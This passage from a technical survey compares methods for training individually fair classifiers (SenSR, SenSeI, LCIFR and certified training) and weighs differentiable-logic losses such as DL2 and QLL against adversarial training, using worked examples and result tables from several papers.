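| A | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.86 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.48 |

If "similar" means "identical except for the group", the only other person similar to A is (0.7, 0.8, 0), who scores 0.66. Deleting the group from the inputs would satisfy the property, but A would still outscore B by 0.18 because the neighbourhood partly reveals the group.

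Now suppose two people are similar if their test results differ by at most 0.05, whatever their neighbourhood and group. Among the people similar to A, the one whose score differs most from A's is (0.65, 0, 0), who scores 0.39. The difference is 0.47, so with $\delta = 0.1$ the clipped loss is 0.37.

The gradient of this loss with respect to the three weights is the difference between the two people, (0.05, 0.8, 1). A gradient step of size 0.1 changes the weights to 0.595, 0.22 and 0.10. The weight on the test result barely changes, and the gap between A and B shrinks from 0.38 to 0.23. Over all possible pairs, the largest difference is 0.05 times the first weight plus the other two weights. With a weight of 0.6 on the test result, the other two can therefore add up to at most 0.07.

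### Where the metric comes from

The simplest definition treats two people as similar if they match on everything except the protected attribute. According to *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024), this definition is too permissive, because attributes such as ZIP codes can correlate strongly with ethnicity.

A learned metric can discount such proxies. Yurochkin, Bower and Sun (2019), in *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness*, choose a set of sensitive directions in the input space and measure only what remains:

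$$d(x,x')^2 = (x - x')^\top (I - P)(x - x'),$$

where $P$ projects onto the space that the sensitive directions span. For Adult, a census dataset used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, they use three directions: gender, race, and the weights of a logistic regression that predicts gender from the other attributes. For text, they collect items that deserve equal treatment, such as first names, and take the directions in which the numerical representations of those items vary most.

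A third way is to write the metric as a logical rule, as Ruoss, Balunović and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations*, do. One of their rules, for law students, depends on the grade average. Two students below 3.4 are similar if their averages differ by less than 0.17, while two students above 3.4 must be within about 0.08. (The appendix prints the second limit as 0.847, apparently a misplaced decimal point.)

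### SenSR: searching for a similar person who is treated worse

Yurochkin and colleagues model their search on experiments with invented job applications. In a well-known example, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés and assigned the names at random. Résumés with white-sounding names got 50% more calls for interviews than those with Black-sounding names.

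Their method, SenSR, automates such an audit. An imaginary auditor may change everyone in the dataset, as long as the average squared fair distance stays within a budget $b$, and tries to make the model's loss as high as possible. This average is a transport cost, the least total movement that turns one dataset into another. Labels must stay the same. The auditor's problem has an equivalent form that handles each person separately:

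$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \lambda b + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \max_{x}\big[\ell(x, y_i;\theta) - \lambda\, d(x, x_i)^2\big].$$

The number $\lambda$ works as a price on distance. Movement in a sensitive direction is free. Training repeats these steps:

1. Draw a batch of people with their labels.
2. For each person, search for the $x^*$ with the highest loss minus the price of the distance. The software first moves only in the sensitive directions, then in all directions with the price applied.
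3. Raise $\lambda$ if the average squared distance exceeded the budget, and lower it otherwise, but never below zero.
4. Update the network with the ordinary classification loss at the points $x^*$ and the original labels.

Training for individual fairness by searching over similar individuals is adversarial training with a penalty on distance in place of the ε-ball. The limit applies to the average distance moved, so the search can move a few individuals far and leave the others where they are.

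Using labels causes a problem that is rare in image classification. Suppose past decisions record A as hired and B as rejected, although the metric puts them at distance zero. For A, the search finds someone like B, and training pushes that person's score towards "hired". For B, it finds someone like A, and training pushes that score towards "rejected". With equal weight on both, the worst-case loss is lowest when the model predicts a 0.5 probability of hiring for everyone like A and B.

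### SenSeI: searching for a similar person who is treated differently

*SenSeI* (Yurochkin and Sun, 2020) compares outputs instead. Its search maximizes $D(f(x), f(x^*)) - \lambda\, d(x, x^*)$, where $D$ is the mean squared difference between the two score vectors and $d$ is now the squared distance from before. Training minimizes the ordinary loss on the original person plus $\rho$ times $D$, so SenSeI relates to SenSR roughly as TRADES relates to the objective of Mądry and colleagues. Yurochkin and Sun see the weight $\rho$ as the main advantage, because it sets the balance between accuracy and fairness directly, while SenSR ties the two together.

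The penalty weight $\lambda$ can reproduce the hard limit in the example. If $D$ is the plain difference in scores, lowering A's test result by $\Delta$ adds $0.6\Delta$ to the search objective, and the penalty subtracts $\lambda\Delta^2$. The best $\Delta$ is $0.3/\lambda$, so with $\lambda = 6$ the search lowers the test result by 0.05 and returns the same person as under the hard limit. The squared distance is 0.0025, so if the budget is only 0.001, $\lambda$ rises and the next search moves less.

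SenSeI guarantees fairness on average. If the largest average difference in output within the budget is at most $\delta$, then at most a fraction $\delta/\tau$ of people have a similar counterpart, within distance $b$, whose output differs by $\tau$ or more. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\tau = 0.1$, that is 10% of people. Yurochkin and Sun propose certifying a trained model by computing this largest average difference on the data, but a gradient search may not reach the maximum, which would make the model look fairer than it is.

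### Results on text and income data

Yurochkin and colleagues trained a small network to tell positive words from negative ones, then checked whether it scored people's names differently. The gaps in the table are differences in average score between white and African-American names and between female and male names. The last column compares the scores for "Let's go get Italian food" and "Let's go get Mexican food".

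| Training | Accuracy (%) | Race gap | Gender gap | Cuisine gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95 | 7.01 | 5.59 | 4.10 |
| Sensitive directions removed from the inputs | 94 | 1.00 | 1.99 | 1.70 |
| Robust training, ordinary distance | 94 | 3.88 | 1.42 | 1.33 |
| SenSR, public list of baby names | 94 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| SenSR, the test names themselves | 93 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 1.11 |

The third row uses the same kind of robust training but with Euclidean distance, so the much smaller gaps in the fourth row come mainly from the fair metric. Yurochkin and colleagues saw what they call fairness overfitting when they built the metric from the names they later tested. The gaps between names nearly vanished, but the cuisine gap was almost five times as large as with the public list.

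On Adult, consistency is the share of people whose prediction stays the same when only the listed attribute changes. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on high and low earners.

| Training | Balanced accuracy (%) | Consistent, husband or wife (%) | Consistent, gender and race (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.9 | 84.8 | 86.5 |
| Sensitive directions removed | 82.7 | 86.8 | 100 |
| SenSR | 78.9 | 93.4 | 98.4 |
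| SenSeI | 76.8 | 94.5 | 96.3 |

Removing the sensitive directions guarantees the result in the last column but hardly helps when "husband" changes to "wife", which also reveals gender. Training with a search does much better on that change but lowers accuracy by 4 to 6 points. Some loss is unavoidable because 31% of the men in the data and 11% of the women earn at least $50,000, so gender and its proxies carry information about income.

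The search adds less on text. Yurochkin and Sun trained a detector of toxic comments and measured how often its classification stayed the same across 50 versions of a comment that differed in one identity term, such as "gay" or "straight". Consistency rose from 62.1% with ordinary training to 77.3% with SenSeI and 72.9% with SenSR. A simpler method, which swaps in a random identity term during training, reached 76.3%. The standard deviations over ten runs are above 4 points, so these results don't show that SenSeI is better than random swaps. Random changes probably work better here than on images because the test terms come from a short list, and half of them were also used in training.

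### Mapping similar people to nearby points

Ruoss and colleagues use DL2 itself. Their system, LCIFR, divides the work between a data producer, who trains an encoder that turns each person's record into 20 numbers, and a data consumer, who trains a classifier on those numbers. A regulator supplies the similarity rule $\varphi$, for example "all categorical attributes except race are equal, and every numerical attribute is within 0.3 standard deviations". The encoder should satisfy

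$$\varphi(x, x') \;\Rightarrow\; \lVert \mathrm{enc}(x) - \mathrm{enc}(x')\rVert_\infty \le \delta.$$

DL2's adversary uses 25 PGD steps to search the people similar to $x$ for a violation. The producer trains the encoder on what this search finds, along with a classification loss that keeps the encodings useful. The consumer then needs only ordinary adversarial training in a cube of radius $\delta$ around each encoded person. Because the encoder is trained to map the irregular set of similar people into this cube, the standard region for image robustness, the consumer doesn't need to know the fairness rule.

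As printed, the producer's loss includes the similarity condition $\varphi$, so it gives little weight to violations near the edge of the region, as happens with an ε-ball. The search already considers only similar people, so the loss could omit $\varphi$.

The certificate doesn't depend on how well training worked. For each person, the producer uses mixed-integer linear programming, an exact optimization method that handles both whole numbers and ReLU units, to find the maximum distance between that person's code and the code of any similar person. The consumer then proves that the classifier gives the same label to every code within that distance, so everyone similar to this person, real or hypothetical, gets the same label. The table compares training with and without the fairness loss.

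| Similarity rule | Dataset | Accuracy (%) | Certified people (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same except gender | Adult | 83.3 → 83.1 | 79.9 → 100 |
| Same except race and gender | Law School | 84.4 → 84.4 | 25.6 → 51.1 |
| Close in numerical attributes | Adult | 83.0 → 81.4 | 59.0 → 97.8 |
| Any gender, close in numerical attributes | Adult | 83.3 → 81.3 | 47.5 → 97.6 |
| Any state, close in numerical attributes | Crime | 84.4 → 81.5 | 6.2 → 63.3 |
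| Any gender, close in numerical attributes | German | 76.0 → 70.0 | 68.0 → 95.5 |

Everyone in the first row is certified, including the 17% whose prediction is wrong. Deleting the protected attributes from the inputs would also certify everyone in the first two rows, so only the other four rows are evidence for training with a search.

*Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations* (Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up for images, uses a generative model to describe the set of similar people, since no simple rule on pixels can express "the same face with a different skin tone". It reports up to 90% more certified fairness.

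### Categorical attributes

Gradient search takes small steps, but a person's recorded race can only be one of several separate categories. Networks usually receive such an attribute as a list with a 1 for the person's category and 0 elsewhere. Ruoss and colleagues point out that letting each entry change by up to 0.3 allows (0.7, 0.3, 0), which still indicates the first category, while a limit of 0.9 allows (0.9, 0.9, 0.9), which indicates none. They instead let each entry range from 0 to 1 and rescale the entries to sum to 1 after every step. The search can then reach any category, though it may also return a mixture that describes nobody. These mixtures affect only training, because the certificate uses whole-number variables and covers exactly the real categories.

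SenSR handles this less carefully, moving through the sensitive directions on Adult with a step size of 10 although gender and race each have only two values in the data. Yurochkin and colleagues report that large steps don't seem to hurt. If the protected attributes have few values, training can avoid the problem by trying every combination of them and running a gradient search over only the numerical attributes for each one. Two genders and five races would require ten searches per person.

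### Certified training over all pairs

LCIFR certifies one person at a time. Benussi and colleagues instead bound the largest output difference over all similar pairs in the input space. They replace each activation function and the metric with piecewise-linear bounds and solve the resulting mixed-integer program, which gives an upper limit on the true maximum. For training, they minimize

$$\lambda\, \ell(f(x_i), y_i) + (1-\lambda)\,|f(x_i) - f(x_i^*)|,$$

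where $x_i^*$ is the similar person whose output differs most. On four datasets, they report guarantees that are orders of magnitude better than those of a competing training method, at the price of more computation. The training term still covers only people similar to someone in the dataset, even though the certificate covers everyone.

Khedr and Shoukry add a computed bound for all pairs to the training loss, but they compute it without requiring the pair to be similar, so it limits the difference in output between any two people. In the hiring example, the bound is the sum of the three weights, 1.1, so training pushes down the weight of the test result as hard as the weight of the group. For similar pairs, it should push down the weight of the test result only a twentieth as hard. Khedr and Shoukry prove that a bound of zero guarantees fairness, but only a constant network can reach zero.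 Giving the bounding method one person and the difference between the two people as inputs would keep the similarity condition, provided the method tracks how the two copies of the network depend on each other.

They report that their training improves global fairness by 96% without a significant drop in accuracy. Their separate verifier does check only similar pairs, but it requires equal labels, and the argument that no classifier keeps its label everywhere applies within each combination of categories. So if every numerical attribute is continuous and has some tolerance, a fair classifier would have to ignore age, income and every other numerical attribute. Requiring the numerical attributes to match exactly avoids this.

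*Correct-By-Construction* (2025) proposed training without a verifier or a search for violating pairs. The network starts from a provably fair initialization, and training then randomizes the sensitive attributes so that the guarantee holds throughout.

### Models that treat everyone alike

A model that gives everyone the same answer is perfectly fair by this definition, as Yurochkin and Sun acknowledge. Ruoss and colleagues add that treating everyone equally badly doesn't conflict with individual fairness either. On their Law School data, a model that always predicted the more common outcome would be right 73.7% of the time and would be certified as fair for everyone.

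The ordinary loss is supposed to prevent this, but the last row of the LCIFR table suggests that it sometimes fails. On German, a credit dataset, 71.0% of test cases have the same label, so always predicting that label would be more accurate than the trained model, which scored 70.0%. The model's balanced accuracy was 49.8%, compared with 50% for a constant answer. The 95.5% certified on German is therefore weak evidence of fair lending. On the other datasets, balanced accuracy fell by at most about 4 points, so the gains don't come from constant answers.

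SenSR's definition of fairness excludes most constant models because it requires a low loss against the labels for every similar person. This protection relies on the labels being fair. SenSeI's fairness term doesn't use labels, so SenSeI can correct biased labels, but only the ordinary loss keeps the model from giving everyone the same output.

### Who decides which people are similar

All of these methods take the similarity metric as given. According to *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022), policymakers have to define it, which is hard because people who are similar in one context may not be similar in another. Even a plausible formula can have odd effects. A hiring example in *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) divides the difference in job experience by the largest difference in the dataset. If the largest difference is 10 years, two applicants 5 years apart have a distance of 0.5.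 Adding one applicant who raises the largest difference to 40 years cuts the distance between the first two to 0.125, so the model must treat them much more alike.

One reply is to derive the metric from people's judgements. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) points to a proposal by Ilvento that does this with a human arbiter. Yurochkin and colleagues prove that SenSR tolerates some error in a learned metric, with a guarantee that weakens in proportion to the error. This helps with estimation error but not with bias in the judgements behind the metric. Kim, Reingold and Rothblum also note in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) that the right metric may not be a simple function of the attributes the model receives. Two applicants with identical records may differ in ways that matter for the job, and no metric on those records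 can separate them.

An advantage of the logical rules of Ruoss and colleagues is that a regulator or an applicant can read them and object. An applicant can dispute whether a four-year age difference should matter much more easily than they can dispute a direction in a 300-dimensional space of word representations. Ruoss and colleagues concede that even a diligent regulator may unknowingly write biases into the rule, and the certificate would then prove that the model follows the biased rule.

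## What logical losses add to adversarial training

An individual-fairness rule compares two people and needs no label, so the ordinary classification loss cannot express it. Such rules are the main reason to build a loss from a formula. But property-driven training also searches for inputs that violate the rule, as adversarial training does, so any gain over ordinary training may come from the logical loss, the search or both.

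| | Ordinary classification loss | Logical loss |
|---|---|---|
| Data points only | Ordinary training | DL2's constraints on training points |
| Worst point found by a search | Adversarial training | DL2's ball constraints and most later property-driven training |

Comparing the two methods in the bottom row would measure what the logic adds, and comparing the two in the right-hand column would measure what the search adds. Most published experiments instead compare ordinary training with the method that uses both, so the logic and the search change at the same time.

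### What the search changed

*Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023) tested several logics without a search, using constraints on images in the training set. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2024) report in an extended version, *Comparing differentiable logics for learning with logical constraints*, that those constraints had no major impact on learning, because a dataset may contain too few violations to learn from. They therefore added a search with AutoPGD, using 20 to 40 steps and 3 to 70 restarts. They also replaced their hand-tuned loss weights with GradNorm, so their results do not show how much the search contributed by itself.

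One of their rules, for German traffic signs divided into six groups such as speed limits and danger signs, shows why a search should matter. The rule requires that, for every image within 16/255 of a given one, each group's total probability be at most 0.02 or at least 0.98. A network trained without a logical loss satisfied it at 96.64% of random points near the test images, but at only 63.61% of the points that an attack found. A loss that is zero wherever the rule holds would therefore be nonzero at about 3% of the random points and 36% of the attacked ones.

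The table shows three of the experiments that used the search. Łukasiewicz logic is a fuzzy logic that scores "$a$ and $b$" as $\max(0, a + b - 1)$. The output-distance rule allows each output to change by at most 0.1 within an input ball of radius 0.4 on MNIST and 0.2 on Fashion-MNIST.

| Rule and dataset | Training | Prediction accuracy (%) | Pass under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign groups, traffic signs | No logical loss | 98.66 | 63.61 |
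| | DL2 | 98.27 | 88.61 |
| | Łukasiewicz | 98.05 | 94.21 |
| Output distance, MNIST | No logical loss | 99.17 | 0.02 |
| | DL2 | 92.97 | 80.82 |
| | Fuzzy logic | 91.02 | 93.47 |
| Output distance, Fashion-MNIST | No logical loss | 89.79 | 0.02 |
| | DL2 | 79.22 | 58.14 |
| | Fuzzy logic | 75.23 | 86.89 |

The two logics differ on the output-distance rule only in how they score a single comparison. For positive $x$ and $y$, the fuzzy loss for a violated "$x \le y$" is $(x - y)/(x + y)$, while DL2's is $x - y$. With a limit of 0.1, the fuzzy loss is five times as steep as DL2's just above the limit and becomes flatter as the violation grows. It therefore puts relatively more weight on small violations, which may explain why more images end up within the limit. The fuzzy loss also gave lower accuracy, so part of the difference may come from a different trade-off between accuracy and staying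 within the limit.

Flinkow and colleagues conclude that strong derivatives matter more than how faithfully a logic follows the laws of reasoning. They had expected the formal properties of each logic to matter, such as shadow-lifting, which means that improving any part of an "and" improves the whole. But the only fuzzy logic with this property did not do best on the traffic signs.

A search adds less when a rule already fails at the data points, because the logical loss has violations to correct from the start, as some of DL2's experiments show.

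### Rules that a label does not determine

For a labelled image, cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the true class. Suppose a network gives a picture of a car the probabilities 0.8 for car, 0.15 for truck and 0.05 for dog, and a second network swaps the last two. Cross-entropy is 0.22 for both. Only the first network satisfies the rule that a car must get a higher probability for truck than for dog. Adversarial training has no term for this rule.

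Fischer and colleagues trained on this rule and on several others that a correct label leaves open.

| Rule and dataset | Where the rule applied | Prediction accuracy, baseline → DL2 (%) | Constraint accuracy, baseline → DL2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class groups, CIFAR-100 | Unlabelled training images | 45.20 → 47.40 | 74.80 → 90.85 |
| Class similarity, CIFAR-10 | Training images | 91.69 → 91.91 | 93.67 → 99.68 |
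| Class similarity, CIFAR-10 | Balls around training images, with a search | 91.89 → 88.99 | 50.47 → 99.42 |
| Interpolation, MNIST | Lines between training images, with a search | 98.27 → 97.60 | 17.58 → 42.19 |

The class-similarity rule has five parts, each for a different true class. For example, a car must score higher as a truck than as a dog, and a deer higher as a horse than as a ship. The rule doesn't apply to the other five classes, which make up half of CIFAR-10, so if constraint accuracy counts every test image, half of them pass automatically. In that case, the baseline's 50.47% under the search means that it satisfied the rule for only about 1% of the images the rule covers, and DL2's 99.42% means about 99%.

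At the data points, the same calculation gives about 87% for the baseline and 99% for DL2. The ball version also required a larger margin, 1.0 instead of 0.01, so the baseline's lower result there is due to both the stricter rule and the search. Only the ball version lowered prediction accuracy, by 2.9 points.

The group experiment used CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes form 20 groups, such as "people" for baby, boy, girl, man and woman. Fischer and colleagues used the labels of only 20% of the training images and applied the rule to another 60% without labels. Each group's total probability $p$ had to be below a small $\varepsilon$ or above $1 - \varepsilon$. DL2's loss for one group, when $p$ lies between those limits, is

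$$(p - \varepsilon)(1 - \varepsilon - p),$$

with derivative $1 - 2p$. Gradient descent therefore raises a probability of 0.6 and lowers one of 0.3, until each group is close to 0 or 1. This makes the network commit to one group, but it doesn't have to be the right group. A picture of a boy that the network confidently labels a bicycle satisfies the rule, so constraint accuracy does not measure whether mistakes have become less serious, as Fischer and colleagues claim.

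The 2.2-point gain in prediction accuracy shows that training with the rule on unlabelled images helped. But the baseline was trained without those images, so another loss for unlabelled data, such as one that only rewards confident predictions, might have helped as much.

For the interpolation rule, DL2 compressed each image to 40 numbers and searched the lines between nearby images with different labels. The rule required the cross-entropy between the output on the line and the corresponding mixture of the two endpoint outputs to stay below 1.5. This limit is generous, since halfway between a confident "three" and a confident "seven", an output that matches the mixture exactly has a cross-entropy of only 0.69. The trained network still violated the rule in more than half of the cases. The logical loss had a weight of 0.01, compared with 0.2 for the ball constraints on MNIST, and the search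 took five steps, so a heavier weight or a longer search might have done better.

The graph experiment needed no labels at all. A network received a graph with 15 vertices and predicted every vertex's distance from a source, counted in edges. The rule for the predictions $d$ was:

- The source has $d = 0$, and no vertex has a negative $d$.
- Along any edge, $d$ rises by at most 1.
- Every vertex other than the source has a neighbour whose $d$ is exactly 1 lower. (The printed formula leaves unclear that this must hold for each vertex, but the rule makes little sense otherwise.)

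These conditions fully determine the answer. Along a shortest path from the source, $d$ rises by at most 1 per edge, so it cannot exceed the true distance. From any vertex, one can also keep moving to a neighbour whose $d$ is 1 lower. Because $d$ is never negative, this walk reaches the source after exactly $d$ steps, so $d$ cannot be less than the true distance. The rule therefore contains the same information as the labels.

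Without labels, DL2 reached a mean squared error of 0.103 on new graphs. Training with labels gave 0.0895, and always guessing 1 gave 0.668. DL2 used the training graphs as they were, without a search, so the result is due to the logic alone. This is the clearest case of a formula replacing the labels that adversarial training needs.

### Rules that a correct label already implies

The 2026 study by Flinkow and colleagues on Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL) used two rules of another kind. The first keeps clothing and footwear apart in Fashion-MNIST. A classifier that gives the true class the highest score satisfies this rule automatically. Adversarial training has a stricter aim, because it also penalizes mistaking a shirt for a coat. The logical loss penalizes mistaking a shirt for a sneaker but not for a coat.

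The table shows results for $\epsilon = 0.1$ and includes the standard deviation of the verified share over five runs. The signed logics, STL and QLL, use a sharpness of 5.

| Training | Prediction accuracy (%) | Pass, attack on own loss (%) | Pass, attack on QLL loss (%) | Verified (%) | Undecided (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No logical loss | 87.4 | – | 35.8 | 19.0 ± 0.0 | 1.8 |
| DL2 | 86.9 | 99.8 | 61.8 | 31.0 ± 19.0 | 36.6 |
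| STL | 87.2 | 99.8 | 56.2 | 25.8 ± 11.9 | 35.0 |
| QLL | 85.2 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 87.2 ± 12.3 | 12.0 |

The baseline's verified share was 19.0% in all five runs, even though the networks were trained from different random starts. This is probably because the rule covers only eight of the ten classes. Trousers and bags, which make up a fifth of the dataset, belong to neither group, so the rule holds for them whatever the network does. If 19% of the tested images were trousers and bags, Marabou proved the rule for none of the other images with the baseline, 15% with DL2 and 84% with QLL.

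The three logical losses used the same region, search algorithm and method of balancing the losses, so the logic caused the difference between them. Timeouts do not explain the difference, because even if every undecided image were safe, DL2 would reach 67.6%, well below QLL's verified share. However, QLL was 1.7 points less accurate than DL2.

As in the robustness experiments, the choice of logic affected the search for violations as well as the weight update. When an attack on the DL2-trained networks used QLL's loss instead of DL2's, the pass rate fell from 99.8% to 61.8%. DL2's search during training probably missed many of the violations that the attack with QLL's loss found.

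The second rule is a stricter version of the die rule described earlier. Each of the 340 photographs shows three faces, so the network must report exactly one face of each opposite pair. With colour values allowed to change by 4/255, Marabou verified the "exactly one" rule for these shares of the test images:

| Training | Verified (%) |
|---|---|
| No logical loss | 6.2 ± 6.2 |
| DL2 | 3.2 ± 3.0 |
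| STL | 10.6 ± 9.1 |
| QLL | 14.7 ± 10.3 |

QLL has the highest average, but the spreads overlap. Its lead over the baseline is 8.5 points, with a standard error of about 5.4 if each figure comes from five independent runs, which is weak evidence of a real difference. The test set also has only 68 images, so QLL's 14.7% is about ten images and the baseline's 6.2% is about four.

Flinkow and colleagues also tested the weaker rule that a network must never report both faces of a pair. This rule is easier to satisfy because an uncertain network can report neither face. The verified share was 12.4% for the baseline and 13.5% for DL2, but between 69.7% and 82.9% for every version of STL and QLL. At a sharpness of 5, STL scored 73.5% and QLL 69.7%, which contradicts the paper's statement that QLL consistently did better than every other logic. Using a signed loss greatly increased the verified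 share on this rule, and it made almost no difference whether the signed logic was STL or QLL.

### Satisfying the formula without obeying the rule

A logical loss can reward unintended behaviour. The 2024 comparison by Flinkow and colleagues includes a version of the class-similarity rule for all ten CIFAR-10 classes. For example, if the probability of cat is at least 0.1, then dog must be at least as probable as frog. Because the "if" part depends on the network's own output, the network can satisfy the rule by keeping the probability of cat below 0.1, which is the same loophole described for safety properties.

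| Training | Prediction accuracy (%) | Random draws pass (%) | Pass under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No logical loss | 62.83 | 64.96 | 36.96 |
| DL2 | 65.54 | 78.23 | 61.69 |
| Gödel | 58.94 | 65.08 | 86.08 |
| Łukasiewicz | 18.66 | 99.97 | 97.07 |
| Reichenbach | 13.06 | 99.93 | 13.25 |

The Łukasiewicz network satisfies the rule almost everywhere but is nearly useless as a classifier. Flinkow and colleagues explain that such networks learn to make "cat" improbable even for pictures of cats. A network that always answers "airplane", with "ship" in second place, would satisfy all ten parts of the rule but be right only 10% of the time. Judging these networks by the rule alone would therefore mean picking one of the worst classifiers. The DL2 network did not collapse in this way and gained some accuracy, so the risk depends on the logic used.

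On MNIST, a rule about even and odd digits had a less visible loophole. The rule requires that if the even digits together have a probability of at least 0.6, the even digits other than the true one have at least three times the total probability of the odd digits, and likewise with even and odd exchanged. With Reichenbach logic, 99.94% of test digits satisfied the rule under attack, and accuracy was 91.10%, close to the baseline's 91.43%.

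Alongside those seemingly excellent figures, Flinkow and colleagues report that the condition on the even digits was always true and the condition on the odd digits never was. The network thus gave the even digits at least 60% of the probability on every image, including images of odd digits. (Their text describes the effect the other way round.) It can still label a three correctly. If it gives "three" a probability of 0.25 and each of the five even digits 0.15, then "three" is the most probable digit and the rule holds, even though the network gives the even digits a total probability of 75%.

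When the threshold rule for strong classification robustness applies to raw scores, a network can also satisfy it trivially by scoring every class above the threshold, as Flinkow and colleagues note. Adding 10 to all ten scores raises the true class's score by 10 but leaves the probabilities, label and cross-entropy unchanged. In Flinkow and colleagues' test with a threshold of 3 and $\epsilon = 0.4$, Marabou proved the rule for 73 of 500 images after DL2 training and for none after ordinary training, but this does not necessarily mean that labels became more stable. The 2026 test with a threshold of 0.7 on raw scores has the same weakness, so the high verified shares for the signed logics there do not guarantee correct labels.

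Adversarial training has none of the three loopholes, because cross-entropy is low only when the true class is probable. It can express fewer rules than logical losses can, but a low loss always means that the network follows its rule as the user intended.

### Logic against adversarial training on the same task

Only the case study by Casadio and colleagues directly compares training with logical losses to adversarial training. They attacked small networks, trained on Fashion-MNIST and on traffic signs, with increasingly strong PGD searches for violations of three properties: output-distance robustness, strong classification robustness and Lipschitz robustness. Adversarial training defended best against violations of the first two. Training with the Lipschitz loss came close behind, and training with the output-distance loss helped less. Only training with the Lipschitz loss gave any resistance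 to Lipschitz violations.

| Training | Accuracy, Fashion-MNIST (%) | Accuracy, traffic signs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.2 | 92.4 |
| Adversarial | 85.1 | 83.5 |
| Output-distance loss | 88.2 | 93.3 |
| Lipschitz loss | 86.6 | 93.1 |

Adversarial training limited output movement better than the output-distance loss did, even though that loss measures output movement. Adversarial training was less accurate on both datasets, however. The comparison is uneven, because the two methods treated the clean loss differently and the output-distance limit of 10 was loose. With more weight and a tighter limit, the output-distance loss might have given more robustness and somewhat lower accuracy.

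A fair test would vary the weight for both methods and compare their robustness at equal accuracy. It would also verify the resulting networks, but Casadio and colleagues ran Marabou only on the ordinary network and the three trained with logical losses.

On this evidence, adversarial training is hard to beat at keeping labels and outputs stable. The Lipschitz loss is useful for a property that cross-entropy does not target. It may also be the better choice where accuracy matters, since it nearly matched adversarial training under two of the three attacks and gave 9.6 points higher accuracy on the traffic signs.

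The other studies do not show what logical losses add to adversarial training, because none has an adversarially trained baseline. In the DL2 paper, the baseline image classifiers used cross-entropy on the original data alone, and the 2024 comparison and the 2025 framework trained their baselines without an adversarial search. According to the QLL paper, its baseline uses neither a logic nor adversarial training. For robustness on MNIST, a baseline scores 0.00% under attack and DL2 scores 99.96%, but ordinary adversarial training would also have produced an unknown part of that gain.

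The size of that part probably depends on the rule. For the traffic-sign groups, a worst-case cross-entropy below 0.02 would give the true class a probability above 0.98 throughout the ball, which satisfies the rule for every group. For clothing and footwear, successful adversarial training would also imply the rule, but it may lower accuracy by making the network separate classes that the rule allows it to mix. For cars, trucks and dogs, adversarial training doesn't guarantee the rule, but it might still help. If the network's outputs barely change within the ball, they keep the order they have on the original image, and most original images already satisfied the rule. Nobody has tested any of these three cases.

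### A formula or a loss written by hand

For simple rules, an expert can write a loss without a logic. Fischer and colleagues mention a network that generates images of galaxies and has to preserve the total brightness. From the formula "the sum of the inputs equals the sum of the outputs", DL2 derives the absolute difference between the two sums, which most programmers would have written anyway. For the car rule, it derives the amount by which the truck's score falls short of the dog's score plus the margin, which is also an obvious choice. TRADES, the established method for stable outputs, likewise uses a loss that people designed for that purpose.

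With logical losses, a single procedure handles any formula in the language. Before DL2, each method that trained on violations outside the dataset was built for particular constraints or kinds of network. The advantage grows with the complexity of the rule. The graph rule combines an "or" for each of 14 vertices with comparisons for every edge, and few people would want to derive and debug a loss for it by hand, or do it again after each change to the rule. In the language of Ślusarz and colleagues, a user can also change the logic without rewriting the rule. The attack and the verifier can use the same formula too, as in the QLL experiments. With a handwritten loss, someone has to check separately that training and verification concern the same property.

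But the user must still make decisions that an expert would otherwise make while designing the loss. Eight translations of the formula for the ten-class similarity rule produced pass rates under attack between 9.54% and 97.07% and accuracies between 13.06% and 65.54%. The 2023 comparison found that the weight of the logical loss is hard to tune and strongly affects the results. Even after adding automatic balancing, Flinkow and colleagues consider it difficult, if not impossible, to say which logic to use for an arbitrary constraint, dataset and network. They suggest studying which kinds of constraint need which mathematical features.

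A general procedure is therefore most useful when a rule is complicated, likely to change or due for formal verification. For a standard robustness requirement, it offers little that a specialist method lacks. On the clothing rule, the most successful logic did best at a sharpness of 1, where its loss is closely related to cross-entropy. In that experiment, the formula served to determine which classes to compare, and an expert who knew the rule could have chosen them by hand.
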